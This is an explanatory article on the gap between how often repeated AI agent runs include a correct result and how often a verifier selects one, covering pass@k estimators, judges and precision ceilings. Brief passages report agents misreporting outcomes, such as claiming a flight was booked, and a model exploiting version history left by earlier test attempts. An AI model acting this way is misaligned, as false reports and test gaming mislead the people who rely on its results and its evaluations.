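# The verification gap in AI agents: why more attempts fail without reliable selection

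## Running an agent many times and choosing one result

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it act. The harness passes the model's requests to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system, returns the output to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model stops. Agents fix software bugs, search for information and handle customer requests, but the same agent may solve a task one day and fail the identical task the next. Running it several times makes it more likely that at least one attempt is correct. Whoever deploys the agent must still choose one result, usually without an answer key, and may overlook a correct one. The *verification gap* is the difference between how often at least one attempt is correct and how often the system picks a correct attempt.

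A *trajectory*, or run, is the full record of one attempt: the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final outcome. The outcome can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Why two runs of the same agent differ

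A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely token, two runs don't match in practice, because arithmetic rounding, parallel computation and the grouping of requests on a server vary slightly from call to call. The timing of the agent's tools also varies.

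Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's success rate varies between repeated runs. They tested every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from GitHub projects, where automated tests decide whether a fix works. They ran each combination ten times, which produced 60,000 attempts. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten passes. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks at temperature zero.

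A small difference in wording early in a run can change the outcome. In one task, which asked for a change to the Django web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run went on to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first then looked in a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Small differences can grow this way because each token depends on all the tokens before it and every tool result feeds back into the model.

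Variation between runs is useful only if the agent sometimes succeeds. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, found that scores varied most between runs on tasks that span several applications and so require more decisions. On one task, however, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. More runs like these would not produce a better result to choose.

### Measuring success over several attempts

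*Pass@1* is the success rate of a single attempt. *Pass@k*, or *coverage*, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Best@k* is the success rate of the attempt a system selects from those k. The verification gap is pass@k minus best@k, measured on the same attempts.

Estimating pass@k takes a little care. One could take the observed success rate p and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this is biased. They ran n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and averaged the following over all tasks:

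pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-sized groups that contain no correct attempt. If the attempts are independent, a random group of k from the n behaves like k fresh attempts, so the estimate is right on average. The simpler formula is too low on average for k above 1. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so underestimating p raises the estimated chance of failure more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

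Suppose an agent makes five runs, A to E, and only A and B are correct. Three of the ten possible pairs (CD, CE and DE) contain no correct run, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The simpler formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With 50 correct runs out of 200 and k = 10, the two methods give about 0.95 and 0.94, so the bias shrinks as the number of runs grows.

Only one of the ten pairs, AB, is correct throughout, so the chance that both attempts succeed is 0.1. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure of reliability as pass^k, with the estimator C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and the grader compares the final database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent gave the customer any facts they needed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues wanted a measure suited to customer service, where an agent has to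 serve every customer correctly. The best agent they tested, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%, so the tasks evidently differ a great deal, with success nearly certain on some and nearly hopeless on others. *CAST* (2026) still reports pass^k, both on τ-bench and on an extension of it.

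Pass@k and pass^k together show how often selection can affect the result. In the example, the other six pairs each hold one correct run and one wrong one. Selection matters only in a *mixed pool* like these, because when the runs are all correct or all wrong, every choice gives the same result. The chance of a mixed pool is pass@k minus pass^k. When Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model DeepSWE-preview as an agent, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%, so 37.4% of pools of five were mixed. A perfect selector would score 52.9%, a random one 34.4%, and one that picked a wrong run whenever the pool had one 15.5%. The stronger Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, and 27.1% of its pools were still mixed.

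*Recovered headroom* measures how much of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k a selector closes. It is (best@k − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1), which is 0 for a random pick, 1 for a perfect one and negative for a selector that does worse than chance. The paper by Chen and colleagues gives an early example. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. A tool that completes code as a programmer types has no tests to run and should offer a single suggestion, so Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model. This solved 44.5% of the problems, which leaves a verification gap of 33 percentage points and recovers 17% of the headroom.

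### Verifiers, and ways to commit to one result

A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt without access to the answer key. Examples include running a program's tests and asking a second model to read the trajectory and judge it. An *oracle* is a perfect verifier. Researchers treat a benchmark's hidden grader as an oracle whenever they compute pass@k.

Real verifiers make two kinds of error: *false acceptances*, where they pass a wrong attempt, and *false rejections*, where they fail a correct one. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) counted both for a set of public checks, using stricter final tests as the reference. The checks accepted 69 candidates from one model, of which 25 failed the final tests. They rejected 39, none of which was correct. For a second model, 11 of the 62 accepted candidates were wrong, and again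 none of the rejected ones was correct. All the errors were therefore false acceptances, which are the more harmful kind. A false rejection wastes an attempt, but another run may still succeed, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong result. If false acceptances occur at a steady rate, they limit accuracy no matter how many attempts are allowed.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish between accepting or rejecting attempts and ranking them. A verifier that accepts or rejects judges each attempt on its own, so a system can keep generating attempts until one passes and can report failure if none does. Ranking compares the attempts with one another and always produces a winner, even when every attempt is wrong.

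A system can commit to one result in several ways:

- A majority vote returns the answer that the most attempts agree on. It is cheap, but it needs answers that a program can match, and two good fixes for the same bug may share hardly a line of code.
- In self-judgement, the model that made the attempts also marks each one right or wrong.
- Pairwise comparison puts two trajectories side by side, keeps the better one and sets it against the next, so k attempts need k − 1 comparisons.
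- An outside verifier may be a test suite, a separate model acting as judge, or a *reward model*, which is a model that people have trained to score the quality of a response.

The basic methods can also be combined. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted voting, in which each attempt's vote counts in proportion to its score. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested all four basic methods on agents and found that each fell short of pass@k.

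### "Large Language Monkeys": coverage climbs and selection stalls

Much of the enthusiasm for repeated attempts goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics, programming and formal proof, and coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising. On a set of competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, coverage c roughly followed log(c) ≈ a·k^b, where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants. The pattern was regular enough for them to propose a scaling law.

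Their one agent experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, and counted each multi-turn trajectory as one attempt. The runs averaged 9.9 steps, according to a later re-analysis, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, against 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24% for $39.

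The comparison with 43% makes repeated sampling look better than it is. The 56% is a pass@250 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of 250 attempts passes the benchmark's grading tests. The 43% system submitted one fix, without using those tests to select it. A team could achieve the full 56% only if it had tests for each fix before anyone had written the fix.

The tests were also not fully reliable. They gave inconsistent results for the same code on 11.3% of the issues, although excluding those issues changed the findings little. In the competition programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

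The mathematics word problems had no tests for checking answers, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, while the selection method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap between coverage and that method's accuracy therefore widened from 42 to 57 percentage points.

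Voting misses the extra coverage almost by definition, because that coverage comes from problems where correct answers are rare, and a rare answer never wins a vote. The reward model could in principle have found those answers. On a set of easier problems, the team read 105 of the written solutions behind correct answers and judged over 90% of them sound, even on problems that the model writing them seldom got right. The written solutions therefore contained evidence that a better verifier could use.

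### What is harder about agents

An agent's run is harder to check than the answer to a math word problem, which is a number that a program can instantly compare with the correct one. The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected each contain about 31 tool calls and their results, and the decisive mistake may be anywhere among them. A verifier that reads this record can be misled, because a run can look convincing even when, for example, the reservation the agent was asked to make is missing from the database. A verifier can inspect the environment instead, but then it has to know what the environment should look like.

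Unlike drawing several answers from a chat model, running an agent several times can also repeat its effects on the outside world. Ten runs of a booking agent could leave ten bookings. Each attempt therefore needs its own copy of the environment, and all the copies must start from the same state. *Planarian* (2026) does this with three operations: a snapshot saves the state, a rollback returns to it, and a fork opens a separate branch from it.

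Copying a project folder is rarely enough, because agents also install packages and start processes. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) mentions the danger of one branch's test runner killing another's. For desktop work, *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that a copy of the files misses whatever the open applications hold in memory. The set-up in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) therefore saves the disk, memory, processor and device state of an entire virtual machine. It runs several continuations from that saved state, has a judge choose one, and carries out only the first action of that continuation on the live machine. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle, as *DeltaBox* (2026) restores a saved state in milliseconds.

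Carelessly copying the test environment for each attempt also makes the statistics unreliable. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. This violates the pass@k estimator's assumption that attempts are independent.

Restoring a workspace from a snapshot, however, does not recall an email or reverse a card payment. Yao and colleagues note that a real service agent has one chance with each user. They could run eight attempts with the same customer because both the customer and the database were simulated. With a live customer, a system can still draft several replies or refunds, but it has to choose among them before it sends anything.

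## How far agents' choices fall below pass@k

A judge can pass every correct run and still not help an agent choose one, if it also passes the wrong runs. Suppose an agent makes four runs at each of ten tasks. On three tasks all four runs are correct, on three all are wrong, and on the other four exactly one run is correct. Pass@1 is then 40% and pass@4 is 70%. If the judge passes every run, the system must pick at random, so best@4 is still 40%.

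A stricter judge might pass only half of the correct runs and none of the wrong ones. On a task with a single correct run, it passes that run half of the time. Otherwise it passes nothing, so the system picks at random and succeeds one time in four. On average, the system gets 62.5% of these four tasks right. Best@4 rises to 55%, which recovers half of the headroom.

Only the four mixed pools distinguish the two judges. Counting how many correct runs each judge recognises can't replace best@k, because the useless judge scores higher on that count.

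### The generation–verification gap is a different quantity

An older and very similar term, the *generation–verification gap*, refers to something that ought to be large. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined it as the accuracy a model gains when it filters its answers through a check:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that checks, and J is average accuracy. The score û_g is g's rating of an answer, and w turns that rating into a weight, such as 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The formula compares the accuracy of the answers that pass the check with the accuracy of all the answers. The difference is close to best@k minus pass@1, which is the part of the headroom that selection gains, while the verification gap is the part still missing after selection. With the lenient judge above, the generation–verification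 gap is zero and the verification gap is 30 points.

Song and colleagues also use a relative version, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to perfect accuracy. Recovered headroom divides by the distance to pass@k instead, so tasks that no attempt solved do not count against the judge.

Even the older term has several uses. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes a factual gap between recognising a fact and recalling it, a computational gap between checking a solution and working it out, and an aesthetic gap between telling good writing from bad and producing good writing. In each case, the gap is an advantage of checking over producing.

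### General AgentBench

Li and colleagues use "verification gap" for the shortfall. Their benchmark, General AgentBench (February 2026), combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks in four domains:

- search, from BrowseComp and WebVoyager
- coding, from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench
- reasoning, from MathHay, where a model calculates with figures scattered through long documents
- tool use, from Tau2-Bench, which simulates customers, and MCP-Bench, which offers a wide range of online services.

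Most benchmarks give an agent only the tools for one kind of task. In General AgentBench, the agent has to find the right tools among 301. Most of the ten models tested lost between 10% and 30% of their usual score.

To study selection, Li and colleagues had five of the models make up to four runs per task: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pass@k rose by roughly 50% between one run and four, from an average of 32% to 46%. Each model then chose among its own runs by pairwise comparison. Averages over the five models show how much of the increase survived:

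| Domain | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Best@4, pairwise | Verification gap (points) | Recovered headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% | 5.4 | 49% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 4.8 | 64% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 16.0 | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% | 14.2 | none |

In tool use, four runs and three comparisons did not improve results on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 60% with one run to 56% with four, although its pass@4 was 81%.

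The tool-use row needs some caution because MCP-Bench gives partial credit, so the figures are not strictly success rates. Gemini's figures are also inconsistent. If its two runs averaged the reported pass@1 of 52.7% and the better run scored the reported pass@2 of 56.6%, a judge that always picked the worse run would still score about 49%. Pairwise comparison scored only 38%, so the pass@1 figure is evidently not the average of the runs Gemini was choosing between. Without Gemini, the recovered headroom in tool use is 13%, still the lowest of the four domains.

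Only the search and reasoning results measure how well majority voting selects an answer, although voting looks better than pairwise comparison in these experiments. In search and reasoning, a model groups the answers that mean the same thing and returns the most common one. This method recovers 57% of the headroom in search and 58% in reasoning, more than pairwise comparison does in either. In coding and on Tau2-Bench, Li and colleagues counted a task as solved if most of its runs passed the hidden grader, which a deployed system cannot use. On MCP-Bench they averaged the scores of all the runs, which gives the expected score of a random pick.

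The third method Li and colleagues used is self-judgement, which they call self-choice. They averaged its results only over runs that the hidden grader had marked correct. The score therefore measures how well a model recognises correct runs, and a judge that passed every run would get a perfect score. Of the three methods, only pairwise comparison measures selection in all four domains.

More runs did not close the gap. Li and colleagues tested up to 16 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in coding and tool use, and pass@k stayed ahead of every method. Voting levelled off, while pairwise comparison improved faster as the pools grew. Voting should level off when votes are counted using the hidden grader, because with more runs its score approaches the share of tasks that the agent solves more than half of the time. The pairwise improvement is more interesting, though it rests on two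 models.

Li and colleagues also argue that the gap does not depend on how they worded the judge's instructions. To test this, they repeated each judging method three times with Gemini's coding runs, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 percentage points. The judges were consistent, but the wording was the same every time, so they might still choose better with a different prompt.

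### The Self-Verification Cliff

The gap also appears when there is much less to read than an agent's long record, where a judge might lose track. Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested two models on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Every answer is an integer, so grading is exact. With eight samples per problem, GPT-5.4-mini found a correct answer to 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%, so it chose wrongly on 11 of the 47 problems it had solved at least once. It recovered 36% of the headroom, which implies a pass@1 of about 35%. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting did not fix selection either, because the wrong answers were too varied.

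The "cliff" in the title refers to the further claim that the gap widens as models get better at generating answers. The stronger of the two models did have the larger absolute gap, but two models cannot establish a trend. A model with more headroom can also have a larger gap while choosing just as well. There is other support for the more modest claim that skill at solving problems does not bring equal skill at checking answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that models with strong reasoning remain weak at verifying their own answers.

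Jain also replaced the model's own judgement with another model's. A stronger judge from a different model family improved selection by 3.5 points, and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse. On 86 problems, that means three more correct selections with the stronger judge and two fewer with the weaker one. It is plausible that a better judge helps, but the experiment is too small to show how much.

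### Whether an outside judge chooses better

General AgentBench seems to point the other way. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same instructions as the self-judging models and had it mark their runs. With four runs per task, GPT-5 scored lower on average in every domain:

| Domain | Self-judgement | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 21% | 12% |
| Coding | 27% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 52% | 48% |
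| Tool use | 58% | 42% |

Li and colleagues suggest "solution familiarity" as the reason. A model's own runs follow its patterns of reasoning, so they may be easier for it to assess than for another model.

However, these are the recognition scores described above, and they favour lenient judges. A model inclined to believe its own work will pass more of its runs, both correct and wrong, but only the correct ones count. With a single run there is nothing to choose between, so any selector that picks a run must score exactly pass@1. The self-judgement scores do equal pass@1 for every model and domain, but GPT-5's scores are lower in 18 of 20 cases. In search, GPT-5's scores average 6%, against a pass@1 of 19%. GPT-5 lost points for rejecting the only run available, and the self-judging models apparently did not.

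*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions and found that judges were biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves and from models of the same family. The bias was stronger in better solvers. Familiarity can therefore raise a recognition score while making selection worse. Models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues think this is partly because such models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

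Those were single answers to questions. For agents, the most direct test of familiarity comes from Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*. They took two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and a much larger one, GLM-5.2, and had each make 32 runs at every task in two benchmarks of command-line work. Then all three judged all the runs. A judge read the task and the log of messages, commands and outputs, without the agent's private reasoning, and gave a score between 0 and 1. The system submitted the run with the highest score, so the results measure selection. They are given here as recovered headroom:

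| Benchmark | Runs made by | Qwen3.5-9B as judge | Tmax-9B as judge | GLM-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 31% | 53% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 22% | 23% | 72% |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 31% | 32% | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 45% | 65% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 44% | 47% | 52% |

GLM-5.2 judged the small models' runs better than those models judged their own, on every pool. On Qwen3.5-9B's TBLite runs, where pass@1 was 42.0% and pass@32 was 85.0%, best@32 was 54.2% when Qwen judged and 64.6% when GLM-5.2 judged. If familiarity were a large advantage, judges should also tend to do best on their own runs. Only GLM-5.2 on TBLite did, and by a small margin. Tmax-9B did worse on its own runs than on any other model's in both benchmarks. The comparison across pools is rough because some may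 be harder to judge than others, but it doesn't support the idea that familiarity helps.

On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 runs. As a judge, it was so lenient that it scored 31 of the 32 runs as successes, and its choice was correct 3% of the time, no better than a random pick. GLM-5.2 found the one correct run every time.

The table is also consistent with Jain's finding that a weaker outside judge does harm. On GLM-5.2's TBLite runs, the small models recovered less than half as much headroom as GLM-5.2 itself. Song and colleagues similarly found that, for single answers, the gain from checking grew with the judge's capability and shrank with that of the model it judged.

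This may explain part of GPT-5's poor results. As an agent in General AgentBench, GPT-5 did worse on both tool-use benchmarks than four of the five models whose runs it judged, so it was generally not the more capable model on those tasks. In search, GPT-5 was the best agent of all ten, but its recognition score was only about half that of the self-judging models. It may have been too strict, or other models' searches may be hard to follow. Scoring GPT-5 on the runs it would have selected could settle the question, but Li and colleagues did not report that. For now, the better-supported view is that a more capable outside judge chooses better than a weak agent does for itself.

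### When checking is much easier than finding

The size of the verification gap depends on the judge as well as the task. A completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, however long it took to fill in, so one might expect the gap to be small for tasks like this. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* traces that expectation to complexity theory, which compares the computation needed to solve a problem with the computation needed to check a solution. The paper argues that this comparison need not apply to a language model if the model works by approximate retrieval of what it has seen.

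Results on Sudoku partly support this. Song and colleagues gave models 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers through its own check added 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing because they could not check their answers, even though the puzzles were just as easy to check in principle.

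Trivia questions have no such asymmetry, because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Filtering raised the trivia scores of Qwen-2 models of every size by less than one point. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of tasks. Checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and less with general knowledge, specialist science and matrix multiplication.

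When Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. This seems to conflict with the result on trivia, but a model that cannot yet state a fact will rarely include it among its attempts, so it will rarely have a correct answer to select. It could still help judge another model's answers, although the same experiments revealed a weakness in such a judge. After further training had replaced a fact with a new one, the models stated only the new version but still confirmed both.

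Web search is one of the clearest cases in which agents can check an answer more easily than they can find it. A typical BrowseComp question asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about the first, third and fifth games in its series. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but once an agent has a candidate title, it can look up each clue separately. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 100 BrowseComp questions. GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to answer a question and 18 to check an answer.

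A system that does not check its answers gains nothing from the asymmetry. GLM-4.5's pass@k rose from 16% with one run to 67% with 32, but a majority vote over the 32 runs scored only 41%. Majority voting did worse with two other models, scoring 22% for Qwen3-2507, which had a pass@32 of 74%, and 15% for K2, which had a pass@32 of 43%.

Zeng and colleagues then turned the search agent into a verifier by changing its instructions. The verifier lists the conditions in the question, searches for evidence on each one, and reports the share that it could confirm. The system returns the answer with the highest share. With eight runs per question, averaged over three separate sets of questions, GLM-4.5 scored as follows:

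| Benchmark | Pass@8 | Majority vote | Best@8 with verifier | Gap with vote (points) | Gap with verifier (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 48.1% | 31.0% | 39.0% | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | 65.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 25.4 | 22.4 |

On BrowseComp, the verifier nearly halved the gap. If pass@1 is the 16% reported for a single run, the verifier recovered roughly three quarters of the headroom. Pairwise comparison recovered about half in General AgentBench's search tasks, where the judge read the run records but did no searching itself. The models, questions and number of runs differ, so these results are only weak evidence that a judge has to carry out the easy check itself to benefit from it.

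The verifier added almost nothing where checking an answer was no easier than finding it. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a question from xbench-DeepSearch, another search benchmark, about how many tokens of context OpenAI's codex-1 agent supports. Confirming the answer takes much the same search as finding it. GLM-4.5 scored 67.6% on this benchmark with a plain vote over eight runs and 68.0% when the verifier's scores weighted the votes.

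Zeng and colleagues' best BrowseComp result for GLM-4.5 was 54%, 13 points below the 67% pass@32, but the two figures come from different runs. To get the 54%, they made each search run continue after its initial answer and then checked every answer four times. The longer runs would probably have had a higher pass@32 too, so the remaining gap is likely wider than 13 points.

On the Chinese questions, easy checking did little to close the gap. GLM-4.5 needed 48 tool calls to answer a question and only 9 to check an answer, a larger reduction than on the English set, yet the verifier narrowed the gap by just 3 points and left 22. A check that takes few tool calls isn't necessarily accurate. A verifier can confirm most of the clues for a wrong answer in a handful of searches, and if it gives that answer the highest score, the system will return it.

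## Why wrong answers that pass the check cap accuracy

False acceptances limit an agent's accuracy no matter how many attempts it makes. The limit depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects correct ones, and how often the agent solves the task.

### The success rate after N attempts

Three probabilities decide what happens on a given task. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The verifier accepts an attempt of either kind with probability

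s = tp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the system makes N attempts and submits a random one of those that pass. If none passes, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an attempt that has passed is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

success after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves a more general version that also covers attempts from several models. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but a/s does not depend on N. This ratio is the *precision ceiling*, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and no number of attempts can raise the success rate above it. Submitting the first accepted attempt gives the same success rate as picking an accepted attempt at random, because the order of the attempts is unrelated to which are correct.

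The table applies the formula to two tasks with the same verifier, which accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. The agent solves the easier task 20% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time.

| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
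| 100 | over 99% | 69% | 87% | 16% |

On the easier task, ten attempts leave a verification gap of 23 percentage points, and accuracy is capped at 69%. On the harder task, a hundred attempts almost always include a correct one, yet the system submits a correct one less than a sixth of the time. The agent needs 50 attempts on average to produce a correct result, but the verifier accepts something after about nine (1/s), so the system has usually stopped before a correct attempt appears.

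Wrong answers that pass the check barely reduce accuracy when there are only a few attempts. Three attempts at the harder task succeed 4.8% of the time, and a verifier that never accepted a wrong attempt would raise that only to 5.3%. Iyengar proves that this difference is never more than N × f, which is small when there are few attempts. A team that tests its verifier on only a few runs per task can easily conclude that more runs will keep helping.

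### Why hard tasks suffer most

The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds. As *Odds Law* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/f

In the example, passing the verifier multiplies an attempt's odds of being correct by 9. On the easier task, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, or a 69% chance of being correct. On the harder task, they rise from 1:49 to 9:49, or 16%. The verifier is equally accurate on both tasks, but the harder one has 49 wrong attempts for every correct one, compared with 4 on the easier one.

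A ceiling of 90% requires odds of 9 to 1 that an accepted answer is correct. On the easier task, the verifier would have to multiply the odds by 36, accepting only one in 40 wrong attempts. On the harder task, it would have to multiply them by 441, accepting only one in 490. Checking raises accuracy most on tasks of medium difficulty. The original verifier raises a solve rate of 25% to a ceiling of 75%, but it raises a solve rate of 90% only to 99%, because there is little left to gain.

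Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so these formulas give overly optimistic results when used with an average solve rate. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of its attempts at 128 MATH problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. Using the solve rate measured on each problem gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

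Applying the formula to the average solve rate can also overstate the ceiling. Suppose the agent solves half of the tasks 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The average solve rate is 50%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 90%. Applied to each half separately, the formula gives ceilings of 99.8% and 15.5%, which average 58%.

Measuring the verifier's precision on single attempts would not reveal the mistake. If the agent in this example tries each task once, 90% of the accepted attempts are correct, since most of them come from easy tasks. When the system retries the tasks whose results the verifier rejected, it mostly retries hard ones, so only 25% of the results accepted on the third attempt are correct. The chance of success on any given task stays the same from one attempt to the next, but hard tasks make up a growing share of those that remain.

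Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem and used a program to compare the final answers with the answer key. Three mathematicians with PhDs then read 100 passing solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from. On problems where the first two attempts included both a pass and a fail, 28% of the passing solutions were faulty. The share rose to 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and to 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. The faulty solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so a check on the final answer alone accepts them. They make up more of the passes on problems that the model rarely solves properly.

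False acceptance also varies between tasks, which can make the ceiling higher than the average rate suggests. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong attempts overall might reject every wrong attempt on nine tasks in ten and accept every one on the tenth. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.9, the ceiling would be 100% on the first nine and 18% on the last, for an average of 92% instead of 69%. More attempts then help on most tasks, but the verifier is useless on the tenth. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls such cases blind spots, where the generator tends to make exactly the errors that the verifier fails to catch.

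Real tests seem to lie between these two extremes. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for competition problems against each problem's public tests. On most problems no wrong program passed, but on a minority many did.

### Weak models that cannot catch up by trying again

The argument about the ceiling goes back to Stroebl and colleagues, who asked in 2024 whether a weak model with unlimited attempts could match a strong model with one. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier. They counted a program as correct only if it passed HumanEval+ or MBPP+, versions that other researchers had extended with many more tests. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a wrong program converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests because their lists contained only integers.

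The experiment used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Each model's accuracy ceiling was the share of its passing programs that were correct. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and for many of them the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. Those models could not catch up using the same tests, however many attempts they made.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and weak and strong models differed more on these tasks than overall. Better tests would therefore raise the ceilings. The estimates are less certain for the weakest models. Even after 1,000 attempts per task, Command Light had no passing program on a substantial fraction of HumanEval+, so its ceiling on those tasks is unknown. Stroebl and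 colleagues gave upper and lower bounds by assuming that all or none of any passing programs there would be correct.

They also removed some tasks where the benchmark seemed faulty. On 28 MBPP+ tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in the extended grader. Keeping these tasks would have inflated the number of false acceptances.

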